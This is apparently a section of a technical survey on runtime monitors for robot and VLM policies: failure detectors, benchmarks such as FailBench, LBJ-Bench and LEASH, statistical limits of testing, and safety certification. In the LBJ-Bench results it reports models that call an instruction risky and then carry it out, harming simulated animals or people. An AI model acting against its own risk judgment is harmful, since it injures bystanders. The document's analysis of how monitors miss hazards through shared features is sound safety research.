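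*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a monitor meant to make such alarms easier to interpret. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a policy's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A program names a feature after a concept such as "bowl grasped" if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and keeps the name only if this also holds in new runs. A simple classifier then tracks how long each named feature stays on and how often it switches, and raises an alarm if the pattern looks like a failure.

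In simulation, the team moved and rotated objects until the policy π0.5 failed in 30% of attempts. The table compares MIND with a monitor that reads all the activations without naming any features.

| Monitor for simulated π0.5 | AUC | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Median delay after the failure began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.991 | 99% | 3% | 10 steps |
| All activations | 0.988 | 95% | 6% | 25 steps |

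The results on a real arm were much weaker. In two tasks, the main versions of both monitors had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.74, and the margins of error included chance. The best variant caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove and raised one false alarm. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to short recordings, since an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

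MIND's explanations cover only what the policy represents. If the feature for "bowl grasped" never becomes active, MIND reports that the policy did not represent a grasp, but the gripper may still be holding the bowl. Any monitor that computes its score from the policy's features has the same limit. If a spill does not change those features, it cannot change the score.

### Making the errors less alike

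One remedy is to take the monitor from a different model family. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this helps only a little. In their larger comparison of 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average. Sharing a company or a base architecture accounted for only about 7 or 8 percentage points each.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement between families. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate the problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have predicted pushes all three errors in the same direction, even if the models reasoned differently.

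A monitor can also use its own vision encoder instead of the policy's features, as the one Ajith and colleagues built does. Adding a second detector is less effective if both use the same encoder. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector of current risk with a predictor of the risk from the next action. The predictor can warn earlier, but both work in one learned representation, so both would miss a hazard that the representation doesn't capture.

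Adding different kinds of sensors makes the monitor less dependent on the camera it shares with the policy, though each kind has its own blind spots. A depth sensor can detect a fallen carton in poor light, but it may miss a millimetre-thick film of liquid, which barely changes the distance to the floor. Clear liquids can also distort the readings of depth sensors that use light. Force and wheel-slip sensors do not depend on how the floor looks. They react only once the robot is on the spill, but they can still keep it from driving further in.

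Robots can also check whether their existing sensors agree. *ActFovea* uses joint readings and recent commands to calculate how the gripper should move in the image, then compares this with the actual camera image. If the joints have moved but the image has not changed, the camera feed is probably frozen. In 2,000 simulated episodes with a frozen image, ActFovea brought the robot to a safe stop every time, after an average of two more small movements. Without its stopping procedure, the robot carried out about 259 more actions.

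ActFovea can also repair some faults. It raised the policy's success rate from 49% to 90% when a pattern covered part of the image, and did not lower it when nothing was wrong. All of these tests were in simulation, and the method does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions. It would not detect the spill either, because the floor looks dry and its image moves exactly as expected from the wheels' motion.

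### Sentinel's two detectors

Combining detectors works best when they detect different kinds of failure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, the earlier example of a plan-consistency check running alongside a VLM.

The consistency check compares each new chunk of planned actions with the previous one over the period where they overlap. A policy may reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but switching between the two suggests that it is failing. At each step, the check samples many possible plans, measures how much the old and new sets differ, and adds the difference to a running total. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

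This detector misses a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that stands still or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. The second detector therefore gives a VLM the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which was acceptable for stalled progress, since that is rarely urgent, but too slow for erratic motion. It needed the video, because it flagged every successful run as a failure when given only a single image.

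Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. In the simulated task below, the policy had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and mostly failed through erratic motion. In the real-world task, a robot had to push a chair and failed in half of its 20 runs.

| Detector | Simulated failures caught | Simulated successes flagged | Real failures caught | Real successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
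| Action consistency | 99% | 7% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o with video | 69% | 5% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Either | 100% | 10% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The VLM added little in the box task, where action consistency alone caught nearly every failure. It was much more useful in simulated tasks where the policy mostly stalled or drifted off course. Action consistency alone caught 44% of those failures, and adding the VLM raised this to 93%. The false-alarm rate per successful run rose by 7 percentage points.

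When either detector can raise an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is between the larger of the two individual rates and their sum. For the simulated boxes, that range is 7% to 12%, and the measured rate was 10%. Two detectors that shared a model would probably raise more of their false alarms on the same runs, which would keep the combined rate down. But they would also miss more of the same failures, so the second detector would add less. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms further, but Sentinel would then have caught at most 44% of the stalled-progress failures.

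Sentinel's detectors use different evidence, but both depend on the robot's cameras. If the robot drove towards the clear spill, its successive plans would be consistent and the video would show steady progress down the aisle, so nothing would trigger either detector until the wheels began to slip.

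## Testing monitors with staged hazards and recorded failures

Most tests of monitors use staged hazards or recorded failures, because waiting for a robot to encounter a hazard, such as a clear spill, is slow and someone could get hurt. A robot that encounters one hazard in 100 hours would need 6,000 hours to encounter 60.

### Four sources of test cases

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
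|---|---|---|
| Hazards inserted into a simulation | Whether the monitor and fallback prevent harm, over many repeatable runs | How real cameras, liquids and flames behave |
| Successful recordings altered to look like failures | Whether a model notices a known mismatch | Whether it notices failures that look different from the alterations |
| Harmless stand-ins in front of a real robot | Whether the whole system works with real cameras, delays and brakes | How often it would fail in ordinary use |
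| Archives of genuine failures | Whether a model recognises failures that nobody arranged | What would have happened if the monitor had intervened |

Simulators let testers stage hazards without risking injury. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun et al., 2026) turns ordinary manipulation tasks into 66 hazardous scenarios by adding dangers such as heated cookware, tightening limits such as the maximum contact force, and requiring some actions to happen in a fixed order. At every step, a program calculates a safety margin, such as the distance to the hot area minus the minimum safe distance. A small positive margin counts as a warning and a negative one as a violation. In one run, the arm lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time in at least one warning or violation zone. The benchmark tests policies, but testers of monitors could use the same margins to identify exactly when each danger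 began.

Simulators also leave a lot out. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, started with 57 kinds of household hazard and kept 17, partly because objects in their simulator have no temperature, contents or damage. Nothing in the simulation can burn, so a tissue box on a lit burner counts as harm because of its position. LIBERO-Anomaly-10 and *WAtcher*'s question set are also simulated and mostly cover physical mistakes.

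Altering a recording takes even less work. *I-FailSense* pairs a video of a robot lifting a red block with the instruction to lift a blue one. The label is certain, but nothing goes wrong in the robot's motion, so a model trained this way may learn to recognise the alteration and little else. I-FailSense was 90% accurate on its own simulated data and 74% accurate on real recordings after light retraining. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested the simulation-trained version on FailBench, it scored 50%, the same as guessing.

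In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm with silicone knives, an electric candle, empty phone shells, fake liquids and a half-body mannequin. A stand-in is useful only if the model reacts to it as it would to the real thing, which is hard to predict. Several models refused to start a task when the mannequin's arm lay on the table, although they had handled similar scenes in simulation. They started at once when the team replaced the arm with a phone or a power strip. Chang and colleagues had the opposite problem in simulation, where models often called a baby a doll before acting on it. Chang's team added a sentence to the prompt saying that everything in the images was real.

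Archives of recorded failures avoid these problems, but an alarm cannot change what happens next in a recording. Archives are also limited to what went wrong in the laboratories that made them, so they are unlikely to include hazards such as a burning landing pad. In one of FailBench's sources, 61 of the 67 selected failures were timeouts.

### FailBench

FailBench, published in September 2026, is the broadest of these tests for robot arms. It contains 2,197 attempts, including 1,176 failures, from 12 real-world and 2 simulated sources. Six of the real-world sources were collected for other purposes, such as comparing policies. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. Each model received the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt, and had to classify the attempt as a success or failure.

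The first two columns of the table show balanced accuracy. The last column covers 30 scripted kitchen failures and no successes.

| Model | Average over sources | Assembly with close contact | Kitchen failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 60% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75% | 58% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69% | 49% | 57% |
| Guardian | 63% | 53% | 30% |
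| RoboFAC-7B | 51% | 50% | 100% |

RoboFAC, a model trained to detect robot failures, caught every kitchen failure because it calls nearly everything a failure. On another set, it labeled 28 of 30 successful attempts as failures. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy, but 79.7% of their test cases were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have been almost as accurate.

The general models did well when seeing which object had moved was enough to judge the outcome, and badly when the outcome depended on whether two things were touching. In one recording, an apple fell on its way to a bowl, but Gemma reported that it was clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, while two other views showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". Navasardyan and colleagues examined these cases without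 a fixed protocol, so the examples don't show how common each kind of error is.

More reasoning did not seem to help. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. A majority vote among the three best models raised the score by only two percentage points and reached just 55% on assembly. The panel included no GPT-6, Claude or Gemini 4 model, so current frontier models may do better. Simulation was at least a good guide for choosing a model, since the simulated and real sources ranked the 13 detectors almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95.

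### Guardian's altered trajectories

*Guardian* is the most thorough attempt to train a detector on successful runs altered to create failures. In simulation, the team changed the robot's actions so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, picked up the wrong one or left it in the wrong place. They could not rerun the real recordings, so they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one, as if the robot had made no progress. The dataset also includes faulty written plans and successful examples, for a total of more than 36,000 examples. The team used about 31,000 of them to fine-tune InternVL3-8B, a general VLM, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

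On test sets that were partly altered in the same ways, Guardian caught 76% of failed actions and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. It caught 96% of the cases with no progress but only 61% of those where an object ended up in the wrong state or place. The 96% figure may be inflated, because two identical images are easier to recognise than a real robot's failure to move anything.

The best test of transfer is UR5-Fail, which contains unstaged failures of a real arm. Guardian judged 77% of its actions correctly, the same as GPT-4o. On two other real-world sets, Guardian scored 86% and 85%, compared with 80% and 79% for GPT-4o. But when Navasardyan and colleagues excluded the two FailBench sources that Guardian's own team had created, Guardian averaged 59.6%, lower than the 63.9% for InternVL3-8B, the model it started from.

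Guardian was still useful on a robot. The team ran three tasks, including stacking cups, on a real arm. In half of the runs, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working. When the model reported a failure, the robot replanned and could retry up to three times.

| Checking model | Ordinary runs completed | Disturbed runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B without the extra training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
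| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Some of the gain over the first row comes from extra attempts. The setup in the second row also allowed them, but the untrained model's mistakes made ordinary runs worse than having no check at all. Guardian compares images from before and after each step, so it can help the robot pick up a dropped cup but cannot prevent the drop.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

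FailBench tests a model as a judge, while other benchmarks give the model control of the robot and record whether it causes harm. Results from those other benchmarks, good or bad, do not establish whether the same model would monitor another policy well.

LBJ-Bench, which Chang and colleagues released in November 2026, tests VLMs as both risk judges and robot controllers in the same simulated kitchen scenes, 91 hazardous and 12 safe. In a typical hazardous scene, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat sits in the door's path. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them. Twelve VLMs first answered whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. In separate runs, they controlled the arm through commands such as "pick" and "place", with a prompt that did not mention safety.

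| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused when acting | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |

Ten of the twelve models classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky, but eight refused in at most 25% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra classified closing the microwave as risky, then closed it and hit a cat. In 49% of the harmful episodes, the model's notes contained no mention of the victim or the hazard. A reminder that the people and animals were living beings raised the refusal rate from 27% to 37% and lowered the harm rate from 37% to 30%.

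Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 3% of episodes, but it failed at the task in 94%, so its low harm rate was not a sign of caution. Vision-language-action models almost never refused, and fine-tuning one of them, π0.5, to do the tasks better raised its harm rate from 19% to 35%.

The gap between how models answer questions about risk and how they act is a reason to use a separate monitor, since a model used only to look for danger may detect hazards that it misses while steering an arm. LBJ-Bench doesn't measure how well this would work, though. The team asked about risk only in the hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Every hazard was also visible from the start, so the test doesn't measure detection delay.

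RoboRisk, the benchmark in *LEASH* (November 2026), includes hazards that appear while the robot is working. For example, a hand reaches into the basket where the robot is about to put a knife, or a cat jumps into a container. In these cases, the robot should stop safely. The simulated part has 15 such tasks, and each model attempted each three times. Harm includes dangerous positions, such as holding a knife above a hand, even if nobody gets hurt.

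The team then added LEASH, which puts a separate, fast decision model between the acting model and the robot. This model checks the instruction before work starts, each action before it begins, and each release or pour just before it happens. It scores safety from the current camera images, and a low score blocks the action and makes the acting model replan. Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds.

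| Acting model | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Safe stops without LEASH | Safe stops with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 39 | 40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 37 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 7 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 29 | 28 |

On the real arm, five models each attempted two of these tasks once. Three of the ten runs were harmful without LEASH and none with it.

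LEASH helped three of the four simulated models, most of all the weakest, but it is unclear how much the checks contributed, because LEASH also gives the acting model 13 written safety rules and Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules and the checks separately. If a hand enters the robot's path halfway through a long movement, LEASH does not run a check until the robot is about to open its gripper, pour or start another action.

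The tests also leave the checks' false-alarm rate unknown, because a blocked action never runs and nobody learns whether it would have been harmful. A team could find out by running each blocked action in a simulated copy of the scene. To measure the monitor's contribution, the team should keep the policy and its prompt fixed and run the same scenes with the monitor on and off.

### Scores that take time into account

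Most of these benchmarks score a whole attempt. A monitor that triggers a fallback needs scores that depend on when the alarm comes.

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Timely recall | Hazards for which the fallback started by the last safe moment ÷ all hazards |
| False alarms per hour | Separate false alarms ÷ hours of operation without a hazard |
| Detection delay | Time from when the hazard became visible to when the fallback started |
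| Harm prevented | (Harmful runs without the monitor − harmful runs with it) ÷ harmful runs without it |

The last safe moment is the latest time the fallback can still prevent the harm. At top speed, the cart in the Simplex example covers its stopping distance in half a second, so its last safe moment is half a second before it would reach a spill.

For an arm, the deadline for acting depends on the task. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 simulated tasks, 27 of which start with a hidden dependency, such as a bottle standing on the can that the robot has to move. The robot must deal with the bottle before the can moves enough to upset it, and the benchmark records when the can first moves that far. A monitor that checked only whether the can reached its destination would miss the problem. About 71% of the successful runs in this benchmark broke a safety condition.

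A team should count a continuous burst of false flags as one alarm, because it triggers one fallback. It should report the longest detection delays as well as the median, along with recall, because a monitor that catches only obvious hazards can have very short delays. To measure how much harm the monitor prevents, the team needs to run the real fallback and compare harm with and without the monitor. The comparison should include hazard-free runs so that it also counts harm from unnecessary fallbacks.

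Accuracy per frame can hide all of this. Suppose a test lasts ten hours at one frame per second, which gives 36,000 frames. It contains 20 hazards, each visible for ten frames, and the fallback must start by the eighth. Three invented monitors produce these results:

- Monitor A never raises an alarm.
- Monitor B flags only the last two frames of each hazard.
- Monitor C flags 18 of the hazards from the third frame onwards and misses two. It also raises 30 false alarms, each ten frames long.

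| Monitor | Wrong frames | Accuracy per frame | Timely recall | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 99.4% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 160 | 99.6% | 0% | 0 |
| C | 356 | 99.0% | 90% | 3 |

Monitor C has the lowest accuracy, but it is the only one that could prevent any harm. Monitor B would also score 100% on a test that counted a hazard as caught if the monitor flagged it at any time.

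### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a monitor catches all 60 hazards in a staged test. Its true miss rate, p, could still be well above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

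When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a monitor catches all 60 hazards in a test, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its miss rate at about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. A monitor that misses one hazard in 20 would still catch all 60 in about one test out of 20. A single miss among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

The limit assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the hazards the robot will meet. Sixty runs past the same bottle on the same floor are weak evidence about other spills. GPT-6 Astra with LEASH caused no harm in 45 simulated runs, which gives a limit of about 7% on the harm rate if every run counts as a separate test. But those runs covered only 15 tasks, and if the three attempts at each task always turned out alike, the limit would be closer to 18%. Each model made two runs on the real arm, for which the exact formula gives a limit of 78%.

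The same reasoning works for failures per hour. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

If a monitor runs for ten hours without a false alarm, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 false alarms per hour, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours without one. A single robot running day and night would need 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in about four months, provided that nobody changed the model, the prompt or the cameras in that time. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

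## What can be certified

Testing alone can rarely show that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, so certifiers also look for proofs about the design and for controls on how engineers change it. In a robot with a VLM monitor, a proof can cover the fallback controller, but that proof helps only if the monitor raises the alarm in time.

### A guarantee with three conditions

AESOP's theorem is an example of the formal claim that engineers can make about such a robot:

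The robot reaches safety if the alarm comes while a fallback is still within reach, the robot moves as its motion model predicts, and the recovery set is safe.

Engineers can test the motion model on a track and verify the controller in advance, but they have no comparable way to prove that a VLM will recognise a hazard it has never seen.

The claim leads to a simple bound on risk. Let m be the chance that the monitor misses a hazard, l the chance that its alarm comes too late, and f the chance that the fallback fails after a timely alarm. An inaccurate motion model or an unsafe recovery set counts towards f. A hazard can cause harm only if at least one of these things goes wrong, so

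P(harm, given a hazard) ≤ m + l + f

The bound holds even if the failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. It can overstate the risk, since the policy may avoid some hazards without an alarm.

| Change | Missed | Late | Fallback fails | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 0.01% | 12.01% |
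| Fallback 100 times more reliable | 10% | 2% | 0.0001% | 12.0001% |
| Fallback 100 times less reliable | 10% | 2% | 1% | 13% |
| Half as many misses | 5% | 2% | 0.01% | 7.01% |

If the monitor has a 10% miss rate, a nearly perfect fallback controller is hardly safer than one that fails once in 100 times. The driving monitor that Runwal and colleagues tested had less than 90% recall on video.

A complete bound also has to include harm from needless fallbacks:

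harm per hour ≤ h × (m + l + f) + a × g

Here h is the number of hazards per hour, a the number of false alarms per hour, and g the chance that a needless fallback causes harm. With one hazard every 100 hours and the numbers in the first row, the first term is about 0.0012, or one harmful event every 830 hours. With 36 false alarms an hour and a one-in-a-million chance of harm from each, the second term adds one harmful event about every 28,000 hours.

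### What certifiers ask of a safety function

A safety function, such as stopping a cart when someone steps in front of it, reduces a risk that may rise if the function fails. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. Detecting people near driverless industrial trucks commonly requires performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

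If a robot meets a hazard every 100 hours and its monitor misses 10% of them, the monitor misses one every 1,000 hours, a rate 1,000 times the limit for level d. The comparison is rough, because the standards' figures mainly cover random hardware faults, such as a broken sensor. A VLM's mistakes are more like design faults, since the same image will usually produce the same mistake. Engineers normally control design faults by specifying what each part of a program must do and testing it against that specification, but nobody can write such a specification for billions of model weights.

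This monitor would need a miss rate of one in 10,000 to miss only one hazard per million hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 independent hazards without a miss, by the rule of three.

The table compares a typical safety-rated laser scanner with two versions of a VLM monitor.

| What certifiers ask for | Laser scanner | VLM on the robot | Cloud VLM that its vendor updates |
|---|---|---|---|
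| A failure rate per hour | The maker calculates one from component data | The team has only a miss rate on test hazards | The miss rate applies only to the version tested |
| Known failure modes | Self-tests detect faults such as a dirty window and stop the robot | A watchdog detects crashes and late answers, but not plausible wrong answers | The same, with network failures added |
| Independence | It has its own sensor and processor | It often shares a camera, processor or base model with the policy | It has a separate processor but often the same camera |
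| Version control | The firmware stays fixed until someone updates it | The team can fix the weights, prompt and software | The team depends on the vendor to keep one version available |
| Proof that changes do no harm | The maker repeats specified tests | The team can repeat its hazard tests before each update | The model may change before anyone can test it |

The onboard VLM can meet the version-control requirement and, with enough work, the requirement to test changes. It does much worse on the requirements for failure rate and failure modes. Independence needs to be measured directly, because a monitor with high recall can still have little value if its failures are correlated.

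Small changes to a monitor need thorough tests. Compressing the weights to 4 bits ruined the driving monitor's recall on video, and a smaller loss would be easier to overlook. If an update reduced recall from 90% to 80%, the monitor would still have about a 13% chance of catching at least 52 of 60 test hazards, and the team might then conclude that nothing had changed.

### Standards in late 2026

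ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of ISO 10218-1, covers industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public. It adds cybersecurity requirements and clarifies those for safety functions, but its table of contents lists no clause on AI. According to a scope summary, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard excludes airborne, underwater, service and consumer robots, so it doesn't apply to delivery drones or household humanoids. Driverless warehouse trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

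IEC 61508 is closer to allowing AI in safety functions. Its second edition, from 2010, is still current, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft of part 1 from BSI, the British standards body, divides software technology into classes taken from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Roughly, existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is enough for class III. The new standard would apply directly to class I, and to class II only with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A general-purpose VLM is clearly not in class I and may well be in class III.

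The extra requirements are also unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the planned first part of TS 22440 as covering both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. According to IEC, the new edition of IEC 61508-2 will add requirements on common-cause failures. These requirements are directly relevant to monitors that share a model or camera with the policy.

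ASTM F3269 applies Simplex to aircraft. Its 2021 edition describes how a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function can limit the behaviour of software that engineers cannot fully verify. The monitor is one of the parts engineers are supposed to be able to trust, so the design suits systems where the flight controller is learned better than systems where the monitor is a VLM.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been drafting a code for autonomous ships and had planned to adopt a voluntary version in 2026 and a mandatory one later. Christensen and colleagues quote draft requirements that a ship detect when it has left its operational design domain (the conditions its automation is designed for), then enter a predefined fallback state, notify the operator and let a person take control immediately. The automation may not change the voyage plan without approval. A VLM that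 chooses among approved short manoeuvres can fit these rules, as they argue, but the quoted requirements don't specify how often it may choose badly.

### European law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the warehouse cart but excludes seagoing vessels, most aircraft and road vehicles, and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

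An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and a blog post by Cristal Standards (2025) describes the resulting uncertainty over whether the phrase covers only models that keep learning after deployment or also models that stay fixed after training. The narrower reading seems more natural, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it without asking an assessment body. If a fast detector stored as normal every scene that the slow reasoner dismissed, its behaviour would change while the robot worked, and it would be much harder to exempt.

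Several requirements matter for any VLM monitor that performs a safety function:

- The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely.
- A log must record new versions of safety software and remain available for five years after each upload.
- Losing the network connection must not create a hazard.
- A protective device must stop the machine if one of its components fails.

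A watchdog can help with the last two. A cloud model makes the first two difficult unless its vendor identifies every version and announces changes in advance.

An update that makes a monitor worse may not legally count as a "substantial modification". The definition covers an unplanned change only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk and also makes certain new protective measures necessary. A vendor could release an update that lowers the monitor's recall without clearly meeting that definition, even though the old test results would no longer apply to the new model.

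The rules on AI in machinery also changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to support a claim of conformity. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the general safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. A manufacturer that wants to sell a VLM-based safety function in 2027 will therefore have legal duties but little specific guidance on how to meet them.

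### Whether a VLM monitor should earn credit

In a safety argument, "credit" is the risk reduction that the argument depends on. If a robot is acceptably safe only because a monitor catches 90% of spills, the argument gives the monitor credit. There are three main positions on whether a learned monitor should receive any.

**Learned models should perform no safety function.** Michael Bearman, the chief safety officer of the warehouse-robot company Vecna Robotics, takes this position in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (July 2026). Bearman would let AI choose routes but wants a separate system whose logic people can verify to decide when the robot stops. The best argument for this is that the safety system has to work when the AI is wrong. A proximity limit behaves predictably in a crowded aisle even if the navigation model has misread the scene.

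The position is weakest on semantic hazards, as one of Bearman's own examples shows. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers received treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. Bearman notes that the safety system took no account of what the robot was carrying, and recommends a risk assessment of each site before deployment. Such an assessment might have identified aerosol cans as a hazard, but it can't cover hazards that nobody foresees. A proximity limit doesn't detect those either, so removing the VLM may leave them with no automatic protection. (A VLM might also have missed the can.)

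A learned monitor can add protection without being counted in the safety argument, which must then hold even if the monitor never catches anything. A team can therefore use an imperfect monitor now, without first proving its recall. Zheng and colleagues come close to this position. They want foundation models to serve as assistants, with independent checks on their output where possible and a verified controller ready to take over.

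But a monitor can still do harm through needless fallbacks, even if the safety argument claims no credit for it. With the numbers used above, each hour it would prevent at most 0.0088 harmful events and cause 36 needless fallbacks. If more than about one in 4,000 of those fallbacks caused equally serious harm, the robot would be safer without the monitor. This assumes that every hazard would otherwise cause harm. If only one in 50 would, the limit is about one in 200,000. The safety argument therefore has to cover false alarms even if it leaves out recall.

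People may also come to rely on the monitor. A manager who sees a cart avoid spills for a year might cut back on floor inspections or raise the speed limit. The site would then depend on a monitor whose recall nobody had to prove. Withholding credit also doesn't settle the monitor's legal status. Under the AI Act's new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A vendor that sells a monitor to prevent injuries will find it hard to argue that the monitor has no safety function.

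**A learned monitor can earn limited credit within a defined operating domain.** The drafts of IEC 61508 and TS 22440 leave room for this, at least for AI in class II. The best argument for giving credit is that modest claims can be tested. A monitor with 90% recall would reduce the number of unhandled hazards tenfold. To show at least 90% recall with 95% confidence, a team needs 29 independent test hazards with no misses, or 103 with at most five misses. IEC 61511 also sets a precedent by letting engineers at chemical plants claim up to a tenfold risk reduction from an ordinary control system that does not meet the full safety standard.

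The domain might be one warehouse, with fixed lighting, a known floor and a list of liquids. The test hazards must resemble the real ones, but the main reason for using a VLM is to catch hazards that nobody listed. Tests with spills can support a claim that the monitor detects spills, but not that it detects "anything dangerous". For a hazard as specific as a spill, a dedicated sensor or a small trained detector might be easier to certify. The robot also needs a reliable way to detect that it has left the domain, for example because half of the lights have failed. Otherwise, the safety case would still depend on the monitor in conditions where nobody had tested it.

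For now, using the monitor without claiming safety credit for it is the easiest of the three positions to defend, provided the team analyses needless fallbacks as carefully as any other hazard. Limited credit is plausible for a few well-tested hazards, but the standards needed to support it are unfinished.

### A safety argument for a warehouse cart

Suppose a cart has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and a certified laser scanner that stops it when a person or obstacle is too close. An onboard VLM looks for spills and other hazards that the scanner cannot detect. It can reduce the cart's speed or request a stop, but it can't make the cart go faster:

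speed limit = the lower of the site's limit and the VLM's limit

The scanner can stop the cart whatever this limit is. The safety argument gives the VLM no credit and consists of five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The cart is acceptably safe with the VLM switched off | A site risk assessment, the scanner's certificate and spill controls | A risk that is acceptable only if the VLM works |
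| The VLM cannot weaken the scanner | A separate circuit from the scanner to the brakes | Any way for the VLM to mute, reset or shrink the scanner's field |
| Needless slowing and stopping are safe | Braking tests with full loads and a map of places where the cart must not stop | A stop that topples the load or blocks a fire exit |
| A VLM failure leaves the cart in a safe state | Tests with a crashed model, a frozen image and late answers | An old "continue" that stays in effect |
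| Updates do not undermine the other claims | Fixed versions, a change log and repeated tests | A change that nobody recorded or tested |

The first claim is likely to be the hardest to support. Suppose the cart meets a spill every 100 hours and, without the VLM, one spill in 50 leads to an injury. That is one injury every 5,000 hours, which few companies would accept. The company can't lower that figure by assuming that the VLM will catch most spills, so it has to reduce the risk by other means, such as trays under the shelves, regular floor inspections or a lower speed limit for the whole site. If those measures are not enough, it needs either a certified way to detect spills or an argument for counting the VLM as part of the risk reduction.

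The second claim holds only if the size of the scanner's protective field depends on the measured speed of the wheels, not the speed that the VLM requests. Many scanners use a smaller field when the vehicle is moving slowly. If the cart brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to react, the cart needs 0.9 metres to stop from its full speed of 1.5 metres per second, but only 0.13 metres from 0.5 metres per second. If the field shrank as soon as the VLM set a limit of 0.5 metres per second, while the cart was still moving at full speed, the scanner would react far too late to someone half a metre ahead.

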